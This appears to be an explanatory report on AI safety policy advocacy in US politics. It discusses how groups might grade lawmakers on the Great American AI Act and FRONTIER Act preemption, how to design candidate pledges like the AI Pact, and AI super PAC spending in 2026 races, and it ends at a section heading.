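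The limits usually apply for the 12 months before a general election, and a group that spends more than £10,000 on such campaigning in that period has to register with the Electoral Commission. Spending for or against one candidate in a constituency has a separate limit of £700. The timing is harder to plan around than in the United States because a British prime minister can call an early election. A group may publish a scorecard and learn only later that it did so within the regulated period.

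## The Great American AI Act: scoring a bill that adds federal rules and blocks state ones

An advocacy group that grades lawmakers has to decide whether supporting a bill should raise or lower a grade. The Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA), made that decision unusually hard. It would have given the largest AI developers new federal safety duties, but it would also have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models. A safety group could reasonably raise the grades of the bill's backers for the duties or lower them for the preemption.

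### What the June draft would have done

The text was a discussion draft, which lawmakers publish to collect comments before they introduce a bill. Four other House members, two from each party, joined in releasing the 269-page draft, according to Roll Call.

*Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the bill's main duties. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits. They could not retaliate against whistleblowers. They would have to hire independent verification organizations, which are federally licensed private bodies, to keep checking whether those plans reduced the risks enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, would issue the licences. The draft authorized $100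 million a year for that office, which had been getting $15 million.

Much of this came from three states. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois went further and became the first state to require annual independent audits, as Trahan noted in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026). Her office said the draft would "federalize" these laws. The draft sorted state laws into three groups.

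| Effect of the June draft | State laws |
|---|---|
| Turn into national standards that states help enforce | SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 |
| Override | California's rule that developers summarize their training data, and part of its law on watermarking AI-generated media |
| Leave in place | Rules on how people deploy and use AI, product liability, and general laws on matters such as civil rights, privacy and copyright |

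The preemption would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it.

### The argument over preemption

Supporters wanted one set of enforceable duties for the whole country. State attorneys general would have shared enforcement with the federal government, so a federal administration that lost interest couldn't have ended enforcement on its own. The state laws are also at risk, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. A federal statute would be much harder for the task force to attack.

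The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, also argues for preemption on cost. It counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and it estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the savings depend on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The bill counts cover AI laws of every kind, so they are weak evidence that frontier safety rules conflict with one another.

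The sponsors also argued that their bill could pass, and wrote in a joint op-ed, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group that wanted to improve the draft instead of rejecting it, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that she joined him because of the announcement of the AI model Mythos and its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

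Opponents thought Trahan had given up too much. States had passed three frontier safety laws while Congress had passed none, and three years is a long time to keep state legislators from responding to new dangers. The ACLU objected that the bill would stop states from enforcing existing protections against AI developers or enacting new ones, possibly including privacy and antidiscrimination rules. Trahan's office answered that general laws on those subjects would survive. Both can be right, because the bill could leave a state's general civil rights law in place while blocking a rule written specifically for companies that build AI models.

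The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, also opposed the preemption, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had started opposing it before the draft was out. ARI's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* describes a month in which ARI and groups including Public Citizen and Encode gathered thousands of petitions against preemption from Massachusetts voters. ARI also ran adverts in the state. Massachusetts legislators had meanwhile urged Trahan not to cosponsor a preemption bill, according to ARI's *Voters Warn Trahan Don’t Let Big Tech Wipe Out AI Safeguards*.

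The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft on the day of its release. The commission's leaders, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment" and couldn't serve as a basis for productive dialogue. The Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* reported that Lieu later stressed the commission spoke only for itself, and that he shared Trahan's sense of urgency. Republican leaders were also unenthusiastic. Majority Leader Steve Scalise favoured preemption but looked to a committee chairman, not to Obernolte, for the legislation.

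### The July bill and the November rewrite

On July 23 the same six members introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It kept the safety plans, audits and incident reports, and included the power to suspend dangerous models. Its preemption was narrower. According to BillTrack50, the bill barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, but let them keep their powers over consumer protection and the protection of minors.

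Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* collects praise for the new text. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode, which had helped gather the petitions, found the new text meaningfully better than the draft. Trahan's office chose these quotes but included some reservations. For example, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

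Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) put more emphasis on that problem. It warned that preemption would start immediately while the private market in audits and assessments would take years to build, leaving a gap. ARI also feared that loose drafting could override state laws protecting patients and consumers. The bill had also dropped the three-year limit, making the narrower preemption permanent.

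The House referred the bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action after that. On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won control of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten version with "floor preemption", meaning that federal law would set a minimum and any state law that protected people better would survive. Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not released the full text by November 29. A member would have to reintroduce the bill once the new Congress convenes in January.

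On December 1, Trahan wrote that the requirements in the July bill had once felt like "the best we could hope for" under Republican control but were now "table stakes". Her update would give independent evaluators embedded access to the largest AI companies and require developers to report near misses as well as incidents. If a developer failed to deal with catastrophic risks, the government could order specific fixes or pause its models. Trahan also wrote that the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which would have wiped out SB 53 and the RAISE Act, was narrowly avoided. Her own June draft would have frozen state rules on AI development for three years, but with federal duties in their place. A scorecard has to judge whether those duties justified the freeze.

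### One cosponsor, three grades

Orr is a fictional House member who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act in July and has done nothing else on AI. A safety group uses the usual American grading scale, where an A starts at 90 percent, a B at 80, a C at 70 and a D at 60, and anything lower is an F.

Under the first rubric, the group judges the bill as a whole and decides that it does more good than harm, so Orr gets 100 percent and an A. A group that decided the opposite would give Orr an F for the same signature.

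The second rubric scores each provision. The group supports three (safety plans with incident reports, outside audits, and the power to suspend a model) and opposes one (the preemption). Each provision is worth 25 points, so Orr gets 75 percent and a C.

The third rubric compares the bill with the law that would otherwise apply. For each of the next five years, the group rates from 0 to 10 how well the law would protect people from catastrophic risks with and without the bill. It assumes that protection would drop while the federal system is getting started, as ARI feared, and that without the bill the states would keep strengthening their own laws. The bill's cosponsors get an A if it leaves people better protected on average, and an F if it leaves them worse protected.

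| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the July bill | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Without it | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

Orr gets an F.

The C depends heavily on how the group divides up the bill. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), verification organizations would get broad immunity from lawsuits. If the group opposes that immunity and scores it in its own row, three of five provisions count in Orr's favor and the grade drops to a D. If the group instead splits the audits from the ongoing assessments and supports both, four of five count in Orr's favor and the grade rises to a B. It's better to publish the provisions side by side without adding them up.

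Even then, Orr may not support every provision. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the six sponsors, called the bill imperfect and argued that Congress needed something that could become law (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A group that wants to know where cosponsors stand on preemption should ask them and print the answer next to the signature.

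A member's absence from the sponsor list is also hard to interpret. Lieu and Scalise both declined to back the June draft, and neither was among the six sponsors in July. A scorecard that gave points only for cosponsoring would give them the same score, although Lieu's commission thought the draft fell short and Scalise worried about anything that might prevent innovation.

### Which law would otherwise apply?

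Orr's F under the third rubric came from one guess about the future. Other guesses are plausible.

| Without the July bill | Average protection | Effect of the bill | Orr's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| States keep strengthening their laws | 6 | −1 | F |
| State laws stay as they are | 4 | +1 | A |
| Congress blocks state laws and adds no duties | 1 | +4 | A |

There was evidence for each row in 2026. Trahan wrote in her December essay that California will soon certify independent evaluators and that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act, which supports the first row. The Justice Department's task force makes the second row more likely, and could push protection lower still. The third row is roughly what the 2025 moratorium would have produced, and the White House later tried to attach a similar ban to a defence bill.

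A group can combine the rows by giving each a probability. If it had put 50 percent on the first in July, 30 on the second and 20 on the third, the expected protection without the bill would have been

0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.4.

The bill's average of 5 beats that, so Orr gets an A. After the election, the group might rule out the third row and put 80 percent on the first and 20 percent on the second. The expected protection then rises to 5.6, above the bill's 5, so Orr gets an F for signing the same text. These probabilities are invented, but the shift is consistent with Trahan's account of how the election changed what Congress could demand.

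It would be unfair to mark Orr down in November for failing to predict an election. The group should write down its baseline when the bill appears and judge each signature by what the member could have known on that date. It can separately score members who still defend the old text after the election.

The baseline also depends on whether the July bill, which barred "new" obligations, would leave existing state rules in force. If those rules kept protection at 4 for the first two years, the bill's average would rise to 5.8, nearly matching the most optimistic row. A group can't be confident of its grade until it has asked a lawyer what "new" covers.

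A floor avoids most of this difficulty because people get whichever protection is stronger each year, federal or state. In the example, if the states keep strengthening their laws, the yearly figures become 4, 5, 7, 7 and 8, an average of 6.2 compared with 6 without the bill. A floor can't leave people with weaker protection than state laws alone would, unless states stop legislating because Congress has acted. But it leaves companies with many of the different state rules they wanted Congress to remove, so the bill may lose votes it needs in the Senate and a president's signature.

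Existing state laws are also a poor proxy for adequate protection. On September 3, five sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the frontier companies to agree on a way of pacing AI development that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, but said it wouldn't replace state, federal or international action. The statement didn't mention the FRONTIER Act or preemption, so neither side of that dispute can claim it as support. But if these sponsors think much more is necessary, a group shouldn't treat a bill that only matches their laws as a success.

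### Grading the people who negotiate

Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) described the backlash in Massachusetts as a preview of what awaits other liberal Democrats who look for common ground on AI. A scorecard can make this backlash worse. AJP Action's 2026 scoring system subtracts 3 points for cosponsoring a bill the group opposes, so Trahan would score −3 for the July bill and rank below a colleague who had never done anything about AI and scored 0.

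Negotiators also sign weak texts to improve them. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he supported the June draft so he and his colleagues could develop a better bill, and he credited researchers and advocacy groups with helping them do it. A group that deducted points in June would have punished Peters for starting a process that produced a text many safety advocates preferred.

ARI and its allies can fairly reply that pressure works. The sponsors narrowed the preemption within seven weeks of the petitions and adverts. Trahan might have agreed to narrow it anyway, since Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reported that she was telling reporters she was open to changes five days after the release. Still, a lawmaker who expects no complaints has less reason to hold out for state powers, and a group that never objects will probably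 see them traded away for little in return.

But a group can apply pressure without giving grades. ARI could stop its adverts or change its message once the text improved, while a low grade stays on a website until the next edition and in opponents' leaflets for longer. A safety group should criticize a discussion draft as strongly as it likes, but not score anyone on it. Once the sponsors introduce a bill, the group can tell them which changes it wants and by when, then grade them on how they respond.

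### Leaving the bill unscored

The July bill is easy for some groups to score. The ACLU objects to the loss of state powers, so it could lower cosponsors' ratings without contradicting itself. A group that wants both strong federal and strong state rules has to weigh one against the other, and people who share those aims reached different conclusions. Bullock thought the bill was the best of its kind anywhere, while ARI's president, Brad Carson, thought it left a serious gap in oversight.

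The group can try several sets of weights, as with Ames and Boyd, and several baselines too. If the grade stays good or stays bad throughout, the group can publish it. If it switches between them, the group should leave the bill out of the score and explain why. The July bill switches. An entry for it could read:

"We have not scored H.R. 9925 (text of July 23, 2026). The bill would require audits and incident reports and let the government suspend dangerous models. It would also block new state rules in some of the same areas, with no end date. Our advisers disagree about whether the bill would make people safer. We list its six sponsors below, with their answers on preemption."

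A scorecard that leaves the FRONTIER Act blank has little else to count, because the act was one of the most important safety bills before Congress in 2026. Lawmakers could also learn that adding preemption to a safety bill protects them from a bad grade. The group can reduce that risk by scoring any vote on the disputed part alone, such as an amendment to restore the three-year limit or to delay preemption until federal auditors have started work. Trahan's rewritten version would probably pass the test, since a federal floor leaves stronger state laws in place, but the group should wait for the full text before grading anyone on it.

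## The AI Pact and what a pledge should ask for

Groups can only score lawmakers after they act, but they can ask candidates for a pledge before there is a bill. In August 2026 campaigners launched the AI Pact, a set of five promises for candidates in the midterms. A progressive political committee funds the pact, an offshoot of the Political Integrity Project, which grades politicians on their fundraising, stock trades and conflicts of interest. More than 15 candidates signed, all of them Democrats except Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska.

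One of the promises is to "advocate for mandatory safety reviews". The organisers meant their wording as a minimum, so signers can go further and, for example, back a pause in development. That was a reasonable choice for a new pledge with about three months to find signers. But a minimum is useful only if people can tell when a signer hasn't met it, and it's hard to tell whether someone has failed to "advocate".

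### Why the signers came from one side

According to the Political Integrity Project's *Integrity Index*, 140 signers of the group's separate integrity pledge were on the November ballot, and 45 of the 535 members of Congress had signed it. The AI Pact reached far fewer people, partly because it started late.

The grades given by the parent group, the Political Integrity Project, may help explain why no Republicans signed, since a Republican with an F had little reason to expect fair treatment from its offshoot. Just before the election, the Project's home page featured 12 races between a Republican and someone else. Every Republican had a D- or an F, and every opponent had a B+ or better. These races had recent polls or spending, so they weren't a random sample. Party also doesn't fully explain the grades, since Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, had an F, as did the average member of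 Congress.

The organisers might have done better with a conservative co-sponsor, and some conservatives are willing to work with the left on AI. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that Steve Bannon had joined progressives, unions and faith groups in backing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a set of 34 principles. But its backers weren't asking candidates to promise anything, and most of the principles would make poor pledges. Almost any politician could claim to support the call to share the benefits of AI broadly, for example. The declaration's opposition to government bailouts of AI companies would work better as a pledge, because a bailout would probably need a vote.

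A group that can't find a co-sponsor could still collect signatures privately and publish them only when it has, say, five from each party, so that nobody has to be the only Republican on the list. But voters would wait longer to see the list, and the group would have to decide what to do if a fifth Republican never signed.

### Could anyone show that a signer broke the promise?

Signers of the Taxpayer Protection Pledge promise to oppose tax increases. If a signer votes for one, the recorded vote is usually enough for voters to see, without an expert's help, that the signer broke the pledge.

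Other pledges vary a lot in how easily someone could check whether a candidate kept them. Candidates who sign the People's Pledge agree to offset outside advertising with gifts to charity (The American Prospect, 2026). The gift is 50 percent of the cost if a registered political committee paid for the adverts and 75 percent if a dark-money super PAC did, so an observer can check compliance by comparing spending reports with the campaign's accounts. American Promise's much looser pledge commits candidates to use their office to advance a constitutional amendment on campaign money. A Wisconsin pledge asked candidates to "refrain from knowingly propagating falsehoods" about elections (Truthout, *Tom Tiffany, GOP Candidate for WI Governor, Refuses to Sign Pro-Democracy Pledge*, 2026). To show that a candidate broke that promise, someone would have to prove that the candidate knew the claim was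 false.

| Promise | Evidence that a signer broke it |
|---|---|
| Oppose tax increases | A recorded vote for one |
| Refuse donations from corporate PACs | A donation in the campaign's public accounts |
| Offset outside adverts with gifts to charity | Reported spending with no matching gift |
| Support yearly increases in cancer research funding | A vote for a cut, unless it was part of a large package |
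| Use the office to advance an amendment | Perhaps several years of doing nothing |
| Avoid knowingly spreading falsehoods | Proof of what the candidate knew |
| Advocate for mandatory safety reviews | A statement against them, or years of silence |

A signer of the AI Pact could win, give one speech in favour of mandatory reviews, and then vote for a bill that blocks state AI laws and leaves testing to the companies. Her office could truthfully say she had advocated for reviews. She might even say the country already had them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed a four-point plan with the White House that relied on independent audits and internal controls. The plan was voluntary, so it didn't make reviews mandatory, but a campaign could easily blur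 the difference.

A promise to vote against any bill that lacks mandatory reviews would be much easier to check, but it would be absurd because, taken literally, it would oblige signers to oppose farm bills. Even if it covered only bills about AI, signers would have had to vote against the Take It Down Act, which deals with sexual images. A checkable promise therefore has to specify both which bills it covers and what the signer will do about them.

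### Sharp wording and the number of signers

Most politicians avoid direct questions about AI when they can. Before the midterms, Axios asked nearly 20 possible contenders for the 2028 Democratic nomination whether they supported Bernie Sanders's call for AI company heads to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Only one answered directly, and none embraced the idea. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff declined to comment. Ro Khanna replied that AI should follow the principles of the pope's first encyclical on the subject.

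They were more willing to talk about data centers. The offices of Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker cited a bill to make data centers pay their own energy costs, and Mark Kelly's spokesperson opposed building them in communities that didn't want them. Voters' priorities were probably part of the reason. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 42 percent of registered voters called limits on building data centers very important or their most important issue.

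Candidates who stayed silent on Sanders's question might still accept some firm commitments. A yes would have sounded radical but committed them to very little, since Sanders was addressing company heads and named no bill. Rahm Emanuel pointed to the same gap when he responded, "A pause is fine — but then what?" Pledge writers can instead ask for a firm commitment in calm language. A promise to oppose one kind of clause in a bill is less alarming than a demand to stop building uncontrollable machines, and much easier to enforce.

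Softer statements tend to attract more signatures. ControlAI asked British parliamentarians to back a short statement saying that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the Commons and Lords, from several parties, had backed it. It helped that members of the governing party could sign without rebelling, because the statement called on the government to keep its own promise. But MPs who signed didn't promise to vote for any amendment or against any bill. The signatures show that concern about superintelligence crosses party lines in Britain, and they give campaigners a list of people to approach, but they don't reveal who will vote for regulation if party leaders oppose it.

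The American Cancer Society's advocacy arm, ACS CAN, uses similarly broad wording in its Cancer Promise, which also has signers from both main parties. Of the 2024 candidates ACS CAN lists, 20 of 31 Democrats and 10 of 30 Republicans signed. In five races both main candidates signed, so the pledge couldn't help voters choose between them. ACS CAN marks everyone else as not having responded yet. That is fairer than saying they refused, because they include Democrats such as Andy Kim and Frank Pallone, who are unlikely to oppose cancer research.

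A made-up example shows what voters can learn from broad and sharp pledges. In it, half of all candidates firmly support mandatory testing of frontier models. A broad pledge attracts 90 percent of these supporters and 70 percent of the other candidates. A sharp pledge attracts 40 percent of the supporters and 5 percent of the other candidates.

| | Candidates who sign | Firm supporters among signers | Firm supporters among non-signers |
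|---|---|---|---|
| Broad pledge | 80% | 56% | 25% |
| Sharp pledge | 22.5% | 89% | 39% |

Before seeing either list, a voter would give any candidate a 50 percent chance of being a firm supporter. A signature on the broad pledge raises that to only 56 percent, but a missing signature cuts it to 25 percent. The broad pledge is therefore mostly useful for finding candidates who won't sign even an easy promise, which is why a refusal like Tiffany's can itself make news. A signature on the sharp pledge is much stronger evidence of firm support, but 39 percent of the candidates who don't sign it also firmly support testing, so it would be unfair to treat them all as opponents.

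A group that cares more about laws than voter information should estimate how many votes a pledge will change. If 100 signers of a broad pledge win seats and each becomes 1 percentage point more likely to vote for testing, the group gains one expected vote. If only 20 signers of a more specific pledge win but each becomes 20 points more likely, it gains four. Nobody has measured these effects for AI, and many signers would have voted for testing without a pledge. But a pledge with fewer signers can change more votes, so the group shouldn't judge a pledge by how many candidates sign it.

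### Promises to refuse money

A pledge can be both specific and popular. Candidates who join End Citizens United's Unrig Washington programme refuse corporate PAC money and support bans on dark money and on stock trading by members of Congress. The programme asks for more than the group's 2018 pledge against corporate PAC money, yet it grew several times faster. End Citizens United (2026) announced that 204 candidates had joined in under seven months, whereas the 2018 pledge took nearly two years to reach 150. End Citizens United (2026) reported that the programme had more than 300 signers by September 2026. The group had tested the policies with voters in competitive districts, and an AI group could do the same before settling on its wording.

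The promise is a burden on the people who keep it. *The Struggle of Being a No-Corporate-PAC-Money Democrat* (NOTUS, 2026) reports one House Democrat's account of having to choose between attending committee and meeting individual donors. That burden makes the promise better evidence of commitment, but it also gives signers a reason to look for loopholes.

The best-known loophole involves leadership PACs, which politicians set up to support their colleagues. According to NOTUS (2026), the leadership PACs of House Democratic leaders, including Hakeem Jeffries, have taken money from corporations and donated to candidates who refuse corporate PAC money. Those candidates can keep their pledge and still receive money that came partly from corporations. Daniel Lobo-Lewis, a co-founder of the Political Integrity Project, called the practice "an issue".

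A pledge to refuse AI industry money would have a bigger gap, because when a super PAC buys adverts, the candidate has no donation to return. CNBC found that the two biggest AI committees had spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates by the end of June 2026. Refusing corporate PAC money would not have stopped any of that spending. The pledge would also need a rule on whether Anthropic's gift to Public First Action counts as industry money. If it does, signers would have to reject help from their allies. If it doesn't, opponents will reasonably say that the pledge targets only one side's donors.

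Under the People's Pledge, a candidate who benefits from outside adverts gives money to charity, which avoids asking candidates to return money they never received. Brad Lander, who was challenging Representative Dan Goldman in a New York primary, signed it and called on Goldman to do the same. If a dark-money super PAC spent $1 million on adverts, the candidate would have to donate $750,000, enough to cripple many House campaigns. That might deter a group from helping a candidate it likes. But a hostile group could buy adverts supporting a candidate it opposes in order to drain that candidate's account, so an AI version would need a cap on the donation.

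A candidate can keep a pledge to refuse money without committing to any policy. An opinion article in Common Dreams makes this argument about AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group. It calls refusing AIPAC's money an easy promise and quotes Khanna, who thinks clear policy matters more. A candidate could refuse every dollar connected to AI and still vote to block state safety laws. Refusing money may remove one source of pressure, but a safety group that wants a particular vote has to ask for it.

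### Whether to bind candidates this early

Candidates depend more on outside groups before an election than after it. A challenger with little money may sign a pledge in September that a senator with six secure years ahead would ignore in February. Voters can also hold the signature against a politician who later changes sides. For challengers, a pledge about one future vote is better evidence than a paragraph on a website, but weaker than a vote in a state legislature.

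A few signers can have influence in a closely divided House. If a bill has 225 supporters and needs 218, eight of them can sink it by voting no. If those eight have publicly promised to oppose any bill that blocks state laws without federal reviews, the sponsors have to add reviews or find other votes. The same eight couldn't block a bill with 300 supporters. In a close vote, they could also do harm if the sponsors dropped the bill instead of improving it.

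The most serious objection is that views on AI policy can change before a pledge expires. In late 2025, when Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a moratorium on AI data centers, most Democrats whom reporters asked rejected it. By the time of the Axios survey less than a year later, candidates from both parties supported state-level pauses, and New York had passed one. The governors of Pennsylvania and Illinois had reversed their support for data centers. If they had signed a four-year pledge in 2025 to welcome such projects, they would have had to break it or ignore their voters. A frontier AI pledge could become outdated as quickly, so it should expire soon and leave the details of testing to later laws.

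Pledges can also make negotiation harder. A pledge against supporting preemption in any form would have kept Scott Peters from backing the June draft of the Great American AI Act as a way to improve it. A pledge covering only the final vote would have let him negotiate, sign the draft and cosponsor the bill before deciding whether the last version was good enough. He might even have got more from Republicans by pointing to a promise he couldn't break. The group should accept that its signers will sometimes cosponsor texts it dislikes.

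Opponents may use the list of signers to pick targets. The two big AI networks had raised more than $200 million by the end of June, according to CNBC. A public list would save the industry's side some research, though it could find most of these candidates anyway through their speeches and bills. The risk is greater for a lone signer in a marginal seat, which is another reason to publish names in groups.

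Critics on the right may object to mandatory reviews themselves. Stokel-Walker reports that Vice President JD Vance suspects the largest AI companies want heavy regulation because it would keep out smaller competitors, and that he has compared their calls for oversight to a "Trojan horse". A pledge to require reviews of every AI product would be open to that criticism. A group can respond by limiting the reviews to companies that already have duties under state frontier laws, which apply mainly to the largest developers.

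Finally, the strength of a promise made to a group depends on the voters who care about it. On the voting-guide site Sway, a group led by Qasim Rashid and Caroline Gleich asks voters to pledge to support only candidates who will stop data centers in their communities. Sway's *No Data Centers* page lists 180 recommended candidates but only 63 voters. A House member is unlikely to change a vote for 63 people spread across the country. A safety group should recruit supporters in a few competitive districts before it threatens any politician with those supporters' disapproval.

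### A model pledge

The draft below is for 2028 congressional candidates. It deals with preemption because members have most often had to make a real choice on that issue.

1. If I am elected to Congress, I will vote against final passage of any bill that would block state AI safety laws before mandatory federal safety reviews begin.
2. A "state AI safety law" requires developers of general-purpose AI models to assess, report or reduce the risk that a model will help cause mass deaths or escape human control. A bill that sets a federal minimum and leaves stronger state laws in force does not block them.
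3. A "mandatory federal safety review" is a check for those risks that federal law requires and that people outside the developer's control carry out. A federal agency must have the power to stop the use of a model that fails. The reviews must cover every developer that the bill frees from a state AI safety law.
4. I may vote for an annual defence or government funding bill that contains such a block if I have first voted to remove it. If leaders allow no such vote, I must have asked for one in writing.
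5. This pledge ends on January 3, 2031.

Like the tax pledge, this is a promise to vote no. It applies to final passage because that vote is usually recorded and comes after the text has stopped changing. A promise to vote yes on every bill with safety reviews would be riskier, since leaders could attach reviews to a bill the signer had good reason to oppose. Signers could still avoid a difficult vote by being absent, so the group should list absences separately and ask for an explanation. Senate candidates should also promise to object if anyone tries to pass a bill they have pledged to oppose by unanimous consent.

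The pledge's definition of a state safety law excludes subjects such as deepfakes, privacy and electricity bills. It contains no compute threshold because an observer has to classify only the legislation, not any particular model. The sentence about a federal minimum lets signers support a federal law that adds protection in states without any.

The definition of a review is stricter than the AI Pact's phrase. It excludes voluntary audits and reviews by a company's own staff. Because the reviews must cover the developers freed from state law, sponsors can't exempt a whole industry in exchange for one token inspection. This also answers part of Vance's objection, since a start-up that no state safety law covers wouldn't need a review.

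The exception exists because signers will sometimes face a bill they can't reasonably defeat. The White House has already tried to attach a ban on state AI laws to a defence bill, and a member who voted no could expect adverts accusing them of opposing soldiers' pay. The written request lets others check whether a signer has met the exception's terms, but the exception also shows leaders which bills to use for a clause they want to protect. The exception doesn't cover large tax packages like the one that carried the 2025 moratorium, so a Republican signer would have had to oppose the party's most important bill. A group that most wanted Republican signers might widen the exception, but this would make the pledge much weaker.

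The pledge ends on the last day of the Congress elected in 2028. A senator elected that year would still have four years left in office, and the group could ask them to sign an updated pledge.

This pledge doesn't commit signers to creating federal reviews. A signer could oppose every testing bill and still keep the pledge, as long as states remained free to act. A group should ask about testing in a separate question and print the answer next to the signature. Presidential candidates would need a different promise, about vetoes, because a veto is the act a group can check.

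### Trying the draft on past bills

Before asking for signatures, a group should check how its pledge, as worded, would have applied to bills from the last few years. A pledge that would have required signers to cast obviously foolish votes needs rewriting, and one that would never have applied is probably not worth having.

| Bill | Would a signer have had to vote no? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | No | It deals with sexual images |
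| House budget bill, May 2025 | Yes | It blocked state AI laws without federal reviews |
| KIDS Act, June 2026 | No | It deals with children's safety |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes, had it reached a final vote | It would have blocked new state rules before enough auditors were ready |
| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | Probably not | Stronger state laws would survive |

The draft would have applied to only one of the three House votes in the table. In the Senate, a signer could have voted to strip out the moratorium and then voted on the budget bill without breaking the pledge.

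The FRONTIER Act is the hardest case, because signers would have had to oppose a bill that some safety advocates had praised. Its sponsors could have won signers back by delaying preemption until the audits began, which some of the bill's supporters also wanted. If Republicans had refused the delay, signers might have helped defeat a bill with outside audits and a power to suspend dangerous models. A group that would regret that outcome should remove the words about timing from its pledge. If it would accept the outcome, it should tell candidates so before they sign, using this bill as the example.

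### Collecting and publishing the signatures

The sponsor, which can't legally be a charity, should send the same text to every candidate for an office on the same day. It should include a lawyer's note on what each clause means and name a person who can answer questions. If the sponsor agrees to a change one campaign asks for, it should send the new text to every other campaign.

American Promise publishes a useful table of signers, with each person's state, party, office sought and date of signing. The table lists one California candidate twice, which would slightly inflate the total if nobody noticed. An AI group publishing a similar table should also link to the exact text each candidate signed and keep "declined" separate from "no reply".

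A pledge also needs a procedure for broken promises. The No Fossil Fuel Money Pledge has a "Wall of Shame" alongside its lists of signers. Public criticism is the main penalty available to most groups, so they have to use it carefully. Before accusing a signer, the group running the pledge should publish the vote, the part of the bill that triggered the pledge and the signer's reply. If two reasonable lawyers disagree about whether the bill blocked a state safety law, the group should record the dispute and clarify the pledge's definition before asking anyone else to sign.

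## Two 2026 races: New York's 12th District and the Nebraska Senate seat

The two leading candidates in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th District had both put their names to the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In Nebraska's Senate race, a network that campaigns for AI safeguards bought adverts for the Republican incumbent, Pete Ricketts, while his independent opponent, Dan Osborn, signed the AI Pact. The signatures, endorsements and adverts about AI in the New York race gave voters and donors little reason to prefer either candidate's policies, while those in Nebraska gave them reasons to support opposing candidates.

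### Bores, Lasher and the money

Alex Bores, a state legislator, helped write the RAISE Act and became the main target of Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light national rules. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which was 42 percent of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

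Other tech committees probably added a few million more. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, Molly White (2026), a writer who tracks election spending by AI and crypto super PACs, counts $105.6 million for this primary and the Ohio and Nebraska Senate races together. Subtracting her figures for the two Senate races leaves roughly $27 million for the primary.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had cosponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. In Calvin's view, the backlash then brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. Leading the Future's co-founder, Josh Vlasto, responded to the result by saying only that the network would keep backing candidates who supported a national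 framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

An industry observer quoted by Fortune (2026) thought Bores's backers had not achieved their aim, which was to be able to say they had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", a remark repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Calvin may be partly right, but he leaves out the $15 million Public First spent on Bores, which could also have improved Bores's poll numbers. Leading the Future can't claim much of a policy victory either, because the winner had backed the same law.

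### What could have separated two supporters of one law

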